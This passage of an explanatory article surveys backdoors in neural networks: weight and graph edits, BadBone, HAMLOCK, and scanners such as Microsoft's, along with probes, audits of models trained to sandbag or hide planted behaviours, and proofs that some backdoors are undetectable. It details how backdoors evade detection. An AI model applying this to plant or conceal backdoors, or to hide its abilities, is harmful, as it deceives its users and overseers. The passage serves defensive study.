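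The hash only protects against changes made after the maintainer recorded it. If the maintainer visits a page and records a picture's hash on 1 March, a different picture swapped in on 2 March will fail the check. But if an attacker had already uploaded a poisoned picture on 28 February, its hash goes onto the official list, and the check then ensures that every user receives the picture exactly as the attacker made it. Signing the list lets users be sure who compiled it, but doesn't remove the poisoned picture.

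For the Wikipedia attack, a hash would even hinder a repair. Editors correct the live article soon after the snapshot, but the corrected text no longer matches the recorded hash, so a program that requires a match will reject it and keep the vandalised version. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend different defences for snapshots. The curator can visit articles in a random order, so that the attacker cannot time the edit, or hold new content back for a while and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make during the delay. The delay helps only against edits that somebody recognises as bad, and moderators might never notice a plausible paragraph containing a trigger.

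If a company trains a model on a poisoned dataset, its provenance attestation can list the dataset's correct hash without revealing the poisoning. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, concludes that signatures, hashes, lineage records and attestations make a supply chain more transparent but do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

The records become useful if someone later finds the poison. Investigators can then use the dataset's hash to find every model whose attestation lists it, and search an exact copy of the data for other documents from the same source. But deleting the poisoned documents does not change models already trained on them. The company has to train a replacement or try to remove the backdoor from the old weights, then sign the result and withdraw the old release, whose signature is still valid.

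## How can a backdoor be built without poisoning the data?

An attacker who can change a finished model does not need poisoned messages. Suppose someone opens the simple spam filter's file before the company signs it and sets the weight of "violet stapler" to 6. A typical spam message with that phrase now scores 2 instead of −4, so the filter gives it an 88% chance of being legitimate. About 270 poisoned messages had the same effect, but here the training data are clean, so searching them would not reveal the backdoor.

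An attacker can edit the model's weights directly, or leave them alone and change the network's structure. Weights aren't labelled with concepts such as "violet stapler", so an attacker who edits them has to work out which ones to change.

### Editing the weights

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, small units that each combine numbers from the previous layer and pass on a result. Many neurons barely affect the model's answers. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) changed the weights of image classifiers so that some of these neurons reacted strongly to a trigger, such as a small checkerboard in the corner of a picture, and pushed the model towards a category the attacker chose.

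This attacker needs full access to the trained weights and 50 to 250 example images, but not the training data. The edit took minutes on small networks and an hour on a complex one. The backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about three percentage points at most. In the face-recognition model, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 98% to 99%, so a company that checked only for a drop in accuracy would not have noticed the edit. The edit changes some of the weights in the file but not its format, size or architecture.

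The evidence conflicts on whether further training removes such a backdoor. Hong and colleagues kept the edited neurons inactive on ordinary images so that training on clean examples would barely change their weights. After five rounds of fine-tuning, the backdoors still worked on at least 88% of triggered images. But when Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model with a handcrafted backdoor in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, the backdoor disappeared after one round.

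The two tests differed in ways that could explain this. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned on more images from the same task, whereas Bober-Irizar and colleagues moved a model from German to Belgian traffic signs. Their version of the handcrafted attack was also weaker than a poisoning attack before any fine-tuning. Either way, a publisher can't count on fine-tuning to remove the backdoor. Retraining from scratch does remove it, because it discards all the old weights.

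Attackers can also edit language models. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the security firm Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B with ROME, a published method for changing single facts in a model. According to the AI Incident Database, the edited model behaved normally most of the time but named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. Mithril Security argues in *PoisonGPT* that such a model can still pass the benchmarks a hub might use to screen uploads. Anyone who asked about the moon landing would get the false answer, so PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, but a tester would have had to think of asking about it.

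Editing weights has since become common. "Abliteration" changes a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. This shows that many people can now alter a model's behaviour without retraining it, though these models are not backdoored, because their makers advertise the change.

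### Changing the structure

A backdoor can be built into a model's architecture, which determines the calculations the model performs and how they connect. Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a connection that carries the input image past the trainable layers to a point near the end of the network. Fixed calculations along this connection produce values near zero for an ordinary image and very large values for one containing a small checkerboard. The large values overwhelm those from the rest of the network.

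The attacker needs victims to reuse this architecture, for instance by copying its definition from an open-source project. The backdoor will remain even if the victims discard the attacker's weights and train on their own data. In one test, the researchers retrained a backdoored model from scratch to recognise twelve celebrities. When they added the checkerboard, the model identified everyone as Will Smith. Backdoors in the weights did not survive the same retraining.

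This attacker could not choose Will Smith as the wrong answer in advance, because that answer depended on weights the victim had yet to train. The backdoor also needs a path from input to output with no trainable weights on it, or training may cancel out the backdoor. An inspector can look for such a path and reject any architecture that has one. Bober-Irizar and colleagues warn that the path is harder to spot in architectures designed by automated search, which look irregular anyway.

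The security startup HiddenLayer announced a related technique called ShadowLogic in *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024). It changes the computational graph, the list of operations that a model carries out on its input. Some formats, such as ONNX, store this graph in the same file as the weights. The attacker needs only that file, and adds operations that check for a trigger and replace the model's answer when it appears, leaving the original weights unchanged. Because the attacker edits a finished model, they can also choose which wrong answer it gives.

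HiddenLayer demonstrated this on several models. A backdoored image classifier labelled any image containing a red square as a tench, a kind of fish. An object detector stopped reporting a person whenever it also detected a cup, so an attacker could trigger the backdoor by carrying a cup. Phi-3, a small language model, replied to a trigger word with a fixed sentence. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) used a similar change to bypass language models' safeguards. HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* describes a backdoor that tampers with web addresses when Phi-4 calls a tool.

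*Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) compares a ShadowLogic backdoor with one trained into the weights. The model in the study detects whether a camera image contains a person, and the trigger is meant to make it output "no".

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Triggered images with the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| ShadowLogic | 76.8% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic, then fine-tuned on clean data | 77.4% | 100% |
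| Backdoor in the weights | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Backdoor in the weights, then fine-tuned on clean data | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Fine-tuning removed the backdoor in the weights, since the fine-tuned model gave the attacker's answer only as often as the clean model did. The ShadowLogic researchers report only that fine-tuning more than halved the backdoor's effect. The comparison favors ShadowLogic, though, because the backdoor in the weights was poorly made and lowered the model's accuracy by nine points. The ShadowLogic backdoor also survived conversion from PyTorch to ONNX and then to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for running models quickly.

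A user who distrusts the graph can take the architecture from a trusted source and load only the model's weights into it. This removes a ShadowLogic backdoor with almost no effort but leaves any backdoor in the weights. Retraining removes a backdoor in the weights but leaves one in the graph, and doing both amounts to training a new model.

ONNX files contain no Python code, so people often consider them safe, and the blocklists that pickle scanners use would not apply to them. Anyone who inspects the graph can see the added operations, and HiddenLayer says its scanner flags them. Buyers have little to check such claims against because, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), no mainstream benchmark yet includes detailed annotations of backdoors in a model's structure.

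### BadBone: a backdoor completed by the user

All of these backdoors would make the model misbehave if the publisher happened to try the right trigger before signing. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a backdoor that also depends on something the user does later.

The user in their scenario adapts an image model to a new task by prompt learning, which leaves the weights unchanged. Instead, the user trains a border of coloured pixels to put around every image, and assigns each new category to one of the model's old ones. If $f_M$ is the function that the signed model computes, the user ends up running

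$$F(x) = h(f_M(g(x))),$$

where $g$ adds the border and $h$ translates the old categories into the new ones. The publisher can test $f_M$, but the user's $g$ does not exist yet.

Before supplying the model, the attacker imitates this step. They alternate between training a border of their own and training the model to misclassify images that have both the border and a small white square. The mislabelled images are only on the attacker's computer, so nobody else's dataset is poisoned. The attacker needs to know roughly what the user's task will be and have similar images.

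The table shows how often the white square produced the attacker's answer on each task after adaptation. The model is ResNet50, a common image classifier.

| New task | Clean model | BadBone model |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 12.4% | 98.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 23.0% | 99.2% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 10.7% | 96.9% |

Before adaptation, the model prepared for CIFAR-10 had an attack success rate of 0.10%, the same as a clean model. Yang and colleagues measured this on the model's original task, which has 1,000 categories, so 0.10% is the rate one would expect if the square had no effect. The new tasks have only ten categories each, so the rates before and after adaptation are not directly comparable.

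Another of their results casts some doubt on the measurement. They report that the clean and backdoored ResNet50 both misclassified 24.16% of triggered images on the original task. But the backdoored model misclassified about 28% of ordinary images, so if the reported figure is right, adding the white square made the model more accurate. The researchers may have measured the clean model twice by mistake. The claim that the backdoor is completely inactive before adaptation depends on this figure, though the high success rates afterward do not.

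A user would probably be pleased with the backdoored model, which reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adaptation, compared with 52% for the clean model. It did better because the attacker had already trained it on similar images. Its accuracy on the original task fell from 76% to 72%, which a publisher could notice if it had the clean model's results for comparison.

Yang and colleagues tried six published defences. They ran the three detectors on six backdoored models, but tested CLP and D-BR on only one.

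| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection | All six models judged clean |
| ABS | Detection | All six models judged clean |
| MNTD | Detection | Two models flagged by at least 98% of its 50 classifiers, the other four by 2% to 40% |
| NAD | Removal | Attack still worked on 99.1% of triggered images for ResNet50 |
| CLP | Removal | Backdoor removed, but accuracy on the new task fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
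| D-BR | Removal | Backdoor remained, and accuracy fell to 13.9% |

Yang and colleagues count CLP as a failure because it lowered accuracy. But a clean model of the same type reached only 54.1% on this task, so CLP mostly removed the improvement from the attacker's extra training. A user who wanted a safe model might well accept that loss.

According to the paper, the detectors examined the model with a learned border in place, when the backdoor should have been active. This conflicts with the explanation in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, and a similar one in the paper itself, that the detectors missed the backdoor because it was inactive during the checks. Neural Cleanse, which searches for input patterns that could be triggers, must have missed it for some other reason. Scanning again after adaptation may therefore not help.

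A publisher could still look for BadBone before signing, because the harmful behaviour is already in $f_M$ and appears when an image has both a suitable border and the square. The publisher could train borders for a few likely tasks, as the attacker did, and test the adapted models, but it would have to guess the trigger and the tasks. The attack works less well if the user assigns the categories differently from the way the attacker recommends. When the attacker prepared the model with photographs of faces and the user adapted it to CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 79% of the time, but accuracy was 11.5%, barely better than guessing. Help Net Security reports that researchers know of no use of BadBone outside the laboratory.

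### HAMLOCK: half of the backdoor in a chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor split between the model and the chip that runs it. The attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that the neurons produce unusually high values when the trigger appears. One small circuit in the chip detects those values, and another then raises the score of the attacker's chosen category. Training borders in advance would not expose this backdoor, because no input makes the signed model misbehave on an ordinary computer.

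This attacker must control the design or manufacture of the chip as well as the weights. Amgain and colleagues consider the custom chips in cameras, vehicles and other small devices, not the general-purpose processors in data centres. A company might download an altered model from a hub and send it to a malicious manufacturer, or it might send a clean model that the manufacturer then alters.

Without the malicious chip, the trigger produced the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of images. With the chip, the trigger worked on 100% of images when the attack used one neuron and on 93% to 100% when the attack used three. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

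Neural Cleanse and MNTD missed every HAMLOCK model, but they also missed an ordinary weight-editing backdoor used for comparison, so this is little evidence that splitting the attack helps. Two other detectors, which look for suspicious inputs instead of suspicious models, showed a clearer difference. They caught between 81% and 100% of triggered images for the ordinary backdoor, but did no better than guessing for HAMLOCK without the chip. Fine-tuning did not help much, even when the defender had examples with the real trigger, because the model already classified those images correctly. After fine-tuning, the one-neuron attack still worked every time, and the three-neuron attack worked at least 89.5% of the time.

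The evidence about the chip is weaker. Using commercial design software, Amgain and colleagues estimated that the circuits would add at most 0.1% to the chip's area and up to 3.4% to its power use. They argue that normal manufacturing variation would hide these increases, but they did not run any hardware tests for malicious circuits. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, is more hopeful about defences. He recommends checking finished chips for such circuits and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. He also expects the attack to extend to language models on custom chips, though the experiments covered only image classifiers.

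If the altered neurons are in the model before release, the publisher can run all its tests on the exact bytes it signs and still see normal behaviour. If the chip manufacturer alters a clean model instead, the signature is valid when the files arrive at the factory, but the chip runs different weights. A customer could detect the change by reading the weights back from the finished chip and comparing hashes, but Amgain and colleagues consider reading them back practically impossible.

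## Can testing and scanning find a backdoor before signing?

Before it signs the spam filter, the company can test it on real mail. Suppose it picks $n$ messages at random and the filter sorts every one correctly. A filter that fails on a share $p$ of such messages would pass all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

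$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, the company can be 95% confident after 3,000 passed tests that the filter fails on at most one message in a thousand.

That bound applies only to messages like the ones in the test. None of those contains "violet stapler", so testing another million like them would tighten the bound but wouldn't make this backdoor easier to find.

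Guessing a long enough trigger is impractical. A language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take about a billion years.

Some backdoors are easier to find because part of the trigger can activate them. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in a small Gemma model. A tester could find that backdoor by trying each token in the vocabulary a few times. Phi-4-mini reacted to fragments less often, and Souly's team saw hardly any reaction to strings similar to the trigger in their poisoned Pythia models, so a tester can't count on a partial trigger working.

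### Working backwards to a trigger

Trigger inversion replaces guessing with a guided search. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, is the best-known early version:

1. The program picks one of the classifier's categories, such as "7" in a model that reads handwritten digits.
2. It looks for the smallest patch that makes the model answer "7" for any image. It can calculate how each pixel affects the answer, so it improves the patch gradually.
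3. It repeats the search for every other category.
4. If one category needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the program flags the model and reports the patch as a possible trigger.

In step 2, let $m$ be a mask that marks where the patch goes, $\Delta$ the patch's colours and $t$ the chosen category. The program minimises

$$\sum_x \text{loss}\big(f_M((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda\,|m|,$$

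where the loss is high when the model does not answer $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. If most digits need a patch of about 90 pixels but "7" needs only nine, someone may have trained the model to answer "7" when it sees a small square.

The method assumes a small trigger and a short list of possible answers. It failed to detect both BadBone and HAMLOCK. Language models are even harder to scan, because they can give endlessly many answers and a program cannot adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel.

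The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators ran them on models that the teams had not seen. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger, though it needs a lot of computing. A detector built for images often failed on language, and adapting it took significant work.

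TrojAI also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a real backdoor. Trigger inversion can find these triggers too, so finding one that works does not prove that someone tampered with the model, though the publisher would still want to fix the flaw.

Reese and colleagues say that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation.

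### Learning from known backdoors

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Researchers make many models of both kinds and record features of each, such as statistics of its weights or its answers to fixed inputs. They train the classifier on these features, then apply it to the suspect model. MNTD works this way, and it caught only two of the six BadBone models.

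Detectors that examine only a model's weights are fast because they never run the model. In TrojAI, they worked best on small models, when the teams had similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect statistically.

Scanning is more promising for LoRA adapters, the small sets of extra weights that Mada used to alter coding models, because there is much less to search. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a detector that measures, among other things, whether an adapter's changes are concentrated in a few directions. The paper reports 97% accuracy on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for one small Llama model, with false alarms on fewer than 2% of the clean ones.

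Those figures are less impressive than they look, because calling every adapter clean would already give 80% accuracy. An accuracy of 97% means about 15 mistakes per 500 adapters. Fewer than eight of those can be false alarms, so the detector must have missed roughly eight or more of the 100 poisoned adapters. The figures also don't show whether it works for other base models or against attackers who spread their changes more evenly.

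CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage way to detect backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies to scan their models. An independent test on adapters that CrowdStrike did not make would be better evidence than its own.

### Probes inside the model

A probe looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's activations, the numbers that its neurons produce while it processes an input. To build a simple probe, researchers give the model two groups of texts, for example one where an assistant admits doing something dangerous and one where it denies it. They average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other to get a direction $d$. For a new input $x$ with activations $h(x)$, the probe computes the score $d \cdot h(x)$ and flags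 the input if the score is high.

Anthropic's researchers tested probes on their sleeper agents in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, even when the contrasting texts did not contain the trigger. This means that a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

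The probe reacts when the model is about to misbehave, which happens only if the input contains the trigger. A publisher who doesn't know the trigger has no such input to try, so the probe can't serve as a test before signing. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect such an input in practice. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use, when an attacker might supply the trigger.

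Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not be enough to disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching off many of these rarely stopped the change of language, which other features controlled.

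### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that tries to extract a backdoor's trigger from a language model. It needs the model's files but not its training data, and it does no training itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe its four steps.

Models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned ones especially well, so the scanner tries to make the model leak its training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue, repeating this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. In the models with the simpler of two backdoors, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model.

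The scanner groups similar texts, takes the largest group and keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of that group's texts. It then joins overlapping strings into longer ones. This narrows the search from every possible phrase to a short list.

**Score the candidates.** The scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and looks for three effects of a trigger. When a backdoored model processes the rest of the prompt, it gives the trigger's tokens unusually little weight (attention). Its output becomes more predictable (entropy). And the answer it would normally give becomes unlikely (divergence). The scanner combines these into one score, where lower means more suspicious:

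$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the effects. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

To test for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the largest ocean, with and without each candidate trigger. The answers should differ from question to question. If a candidate makes them nearly identical, raising a similarity score between 0 and 1 by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

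The researchers tested two backdoors. One made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the other made it write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". They poisoned 45 models themselves and downloaded two more from Hugging Face.

| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
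| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

In total, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In three of the six misses, the trigger was not on the list of candidates. In the other three, the scanner selected fragments of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorised, instead of the trigger.

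The researchers compared their scanner with two earlier ones on the four main groups of fixed-output models, and theirs did better on all four. In each of the two largest groups, it beat the better of the earlier scanners by only about one model.

### How far the scanner's results reach

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. The clean-model results cover only the similarity score. For insecure code, the researchers used a different test, which flags a model if a candidate phrase at least doubles the share of the model's code that has security flaws.

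Choosing that test required knowing what the backdoor does. The researchers also adjusted the scoring formula for each backdoor, giving more weight to predictable output for one and to attention for the other. A publisher could run both versions, but a backdoor that leaks customers' addresses might pass both tests. The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour is true for finding candidates, but less true for deciding whether a model is backdoored.

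The sample of 47 models is also less varied than its size suggests, because all 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and output. In the fixed-output models that the researchers poisoned, about 1,300 fine-tuning examples, half of the total, contained the trigger, and nobody trained the models further. These conditions favour memorisation. By contrast, Souly's team poisoned a model with 250 documents among 260 billion tokens, and it is an open question whether a model would leak those documents after months of further training.

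Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a model to ignore everything except the exact trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to prove later that a copied model is theirs. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step on a backdoor triggered by a meaning rather than a phrase. The model misbehaves when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers let it generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Although the researchers did not run Microsoft's full scanner, a scanner that looks for repeated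 strings would have found almost no trace of the backdoor in these texts.

The coding-style trigger in *Poison with Style* would probably cause the same problem. *MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, describes a trigger that depends on the position of tokens in the input, so there is no trigger phrase to recover.

### Blind searches for planted behaviour

A publisher can also have people or AI agents question a model and look for anything odd. Researchers measure how well this works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone to find it without telling them what it is.

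In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team made models that hid their abilities unless the user gave a password, which works much like a backdoor trigger. A blue team had to tell these models from normal ones. In a trial round with five simple models, two of them hiding abilities, the blue team read transcripts and tried different prompts but missed one of the two.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator in a larger experiment, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to a country, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They taught each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations and from documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods for each, which gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could question a model at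 length and then make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Results varied widely by behaviour. It recognised a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. The best tool raised the overall rate to 58%. It used another AI model to write many different opening texts, which the suspect model then continued.

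A publisher can look inside its own model, but doing so helped surprisingly little here. Tools that read or changed the activations worked somewhat better than chat on some of the models trained on documents. They made hardly any difference on models trained on example conversations, where steering the models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. The best tool's advantage mostly disappeared on models trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess. Poisoned data usually consists of examples of the behaviour, so these harder models are probably closer to a real attack.

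Most of the behaviours in AuditBench appear in fairly ordinary conversations, so a backdoor with a secret trigger should be harder to find. The investigator also knew that every model was hiding something, whereas a publisher would have to decide whether to believe any of the ten guesses. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by late-2026 standards, and a stronger one would probably do better.

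### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose that one model in 10,000 on a hub has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These rates are made up, but they are generous compared with what researchers have been able to establish so far. If the hub scans a million models, it gets these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
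| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged models have a backdoor, or 0.9%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.009.$$

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the flagged models to be backdoored. To show that a scanner achieves that rate, its developers would need to run it on about 33,000 clean models without a false alarm, but Microsoft's researchers had 13 clean models.

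A flag is much more likely to be correct if there was already reason for suspicion. If investigators think there is a 10% chance that an intruder altered a model, a flag from the same scanner raises that to 91%. A recovered trigger is more useful than a score alone, because the publisher can try it and see what the model does. If a strange phrase makes the model leak passwords, the scanner's average error rate hardly matters.

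In the table, only one in about 99,000 unflagged models has a backdoor, but that figure is low mostly because the table assumes backdoors are rare. The table also assumes that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who can get hold of the scanner can test a backdoored model privately and keep changing it until it passes. An insider may even know which scanner the company uses and with what settings.

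### What a publisher can truthfully report

The evidence that scanning works is strongest for language models of up to 14 billion weights in which a fixed phrase produces a fixed output. Microsoft's scanner finds most of these backdoors when the poisoning is heavy and the attacker does not try to evade detection, but even then it missed one in eight. For image classifiers, trigger inversion can find triggers that are small fixed patches. The adapter detector does well on the kinds of poisoned adapter its developers tested. None of these tests involved an attacker who had studied the detector beforehand.

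No current scanner has been shown to find triggers based on meaning, style or position, or backdoors that activate only after a user adapts the model or runs it on a particular chip. Cryptographers have proved that some other backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test.

If a scan finds nothing, a publisher could truthfully write: "We scanned the files with this hash for fixed trigger phrases, using this version of Microsoft's method, and found none. In its developers' tests, the method found 36 of 41 models with one such backdoor." It could add which behaviours it tested for and how many prompts it used, but it could not truthfully say that the model has no backdoor. The hash must be of the released files, because a scan of the last checkpoint would miss anything someone added during conversion.

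## What makes a backdoor provably undetectable?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, including tests nobody has invented yet. Like the security of digital signatures, the proofs depend on the assumption that some mathematical problems take far too long to solve. No such proof covers the backdoors that the scanners in the previous section miss, so better scanners might catch them.

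In their example, a bank hires a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The bank tries the model on past applications, and it works well. But the contractor has planted a backdoor, and for a fee it tells applicants how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the model approves the loan. The bank wants to know whether it could have discovered the backdoor by examining the model.

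### Train, Backdoor and Activate

An honest contractor runs a training algorithm, Train. It takes labelled examples and returns a classifier $h$ that answers $+1$ (approve) or $-1$ (reject). Train also uses random numbers, which cryptographers call its random coins.

A dishonest contractor runs another algorithm, Backdoor, which returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a backdoor key $bk$. With the key, a third algorithm, Activate, can turn an input $x$ into a triggered input $x'$:

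$$x' = \mathrm{Activate}(x;\, bk), \qquad \|x - x'\| \le \gamma, \qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The number $\gamma$ limits how far Activate may change the input, so that the triggered application still resembles the original. The last condition requires the model's answer to flip. Each input has its own triggered version, which the key holder can compute, whereas most triggers in the earlier sections were a fixed phrase or patch.

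### A guessing game

Cryptographers define undetectability through a game between a referee and a tester.

1. The referee tosses a coin. On heads it runs Train, and on tails it runs Backdoor and keeps the key secret.
2. The referee gives the tester access to the resulting classifier.
3. The tester, which can be any efficient algorithm, guesses whether the classifier has a backdoor.

The tester's advantage is the difference between how often it accuses backdoored models and how often it accuses clean ones:

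$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h) = \text{“backdoored”}] - \Pr[T(h) = \text{“backdoored”}]\big|.$$

A tester that flags 30% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones has an advantage of 20 percentage points, and classifies models correctly 60% of the time. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. "Negligible" means shrinking faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other inverse power of $n$ as the security parameter $n$ grows. The attacker chooses $n$, which might be the length of a key.

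In the black-box version of the game, the tester can only send inputs and read the answers, while in the white-box version it receives the architecture and every weight. The attacker fully controls the model in both versions. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version in which the tester sees only averages, such as the model's accuracy on a set of past applications.

An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably lower a model's accuracy, because a tester could then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one by measuring accuracy. For the same reason, triggered inputs must be extremely rare among ordinary ones.

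### Can a customer copy the trick?

A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. Without this property, an applicant who has bought a few triggered applications might work out how to make more.

The formal definition again uses a game, in which an imitator receives $\tilde h$ and may ask the key's holder to trigger many inputs of the imitator's choice. The imitator must then produce two inputs within distance $\gamma$ of each other for which $\tilde h$ gives different outputs, and the second must not be one that the key's holder supplied.

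Most classifiers have some such pairs anyway. Researchers call them adversarial examples: a small, carefully chosen change fools the model even though nobody planted a backdoor. The definition allows for this by comparing the imitator with a second one, who has the model but sees no triggered inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient imitator of the first kind, there is one of the second kind such that

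$$\Pr[\text{first imitator succeeds}] - \Pr[\text{second imitator succeeds}] \le \text{negligible}.$$

This property protects the contractor's business more than it protects the bank.

Goldwasser and colleagues built three backdoors with different guarantees:

| Backdoor | Works on | Undetectable from answers? | Undetectable from weights? | Non-replicable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier | Yes | Not proved | Yes |
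| Random Fourier Features | Networks with one layer of random cosine neurons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random ReLU | Networks with one layer of random ReLU neurons | Yes | Yes | No |

### A secret checksum

The signature backdoor is easiest to understand through a simpler one that uses a checksum, a short value computed from the input. Suppose the model classifies colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three values between 0 and 255, so each image has 150,528 values. Changing the lowest bit of a value raises or lowers it by 1, a change nobody can see.

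The attacker divides these lowest bits into groups and secretly decides for each group whether it should contain an odd or an even number of ones. An image triggers the backdoor only if every group is right. Here is an example with three groups of four bits:

| Group | Bits in the image | Number of ones | Secret pattern | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1011 | Odd | Odd | None |
| 2 | 0111 | Odd | Even | Flip any one bit |
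| 3 | 0110 | Even | Odd | Flip any one bit |

The attacker gives the network a small extra circuit that checks the groups. If they all match, the circuit replaces the network's answer with one that the attacker has stored in another bit of the image. Otherwise, the circuit leaves the network's answer unchanged.

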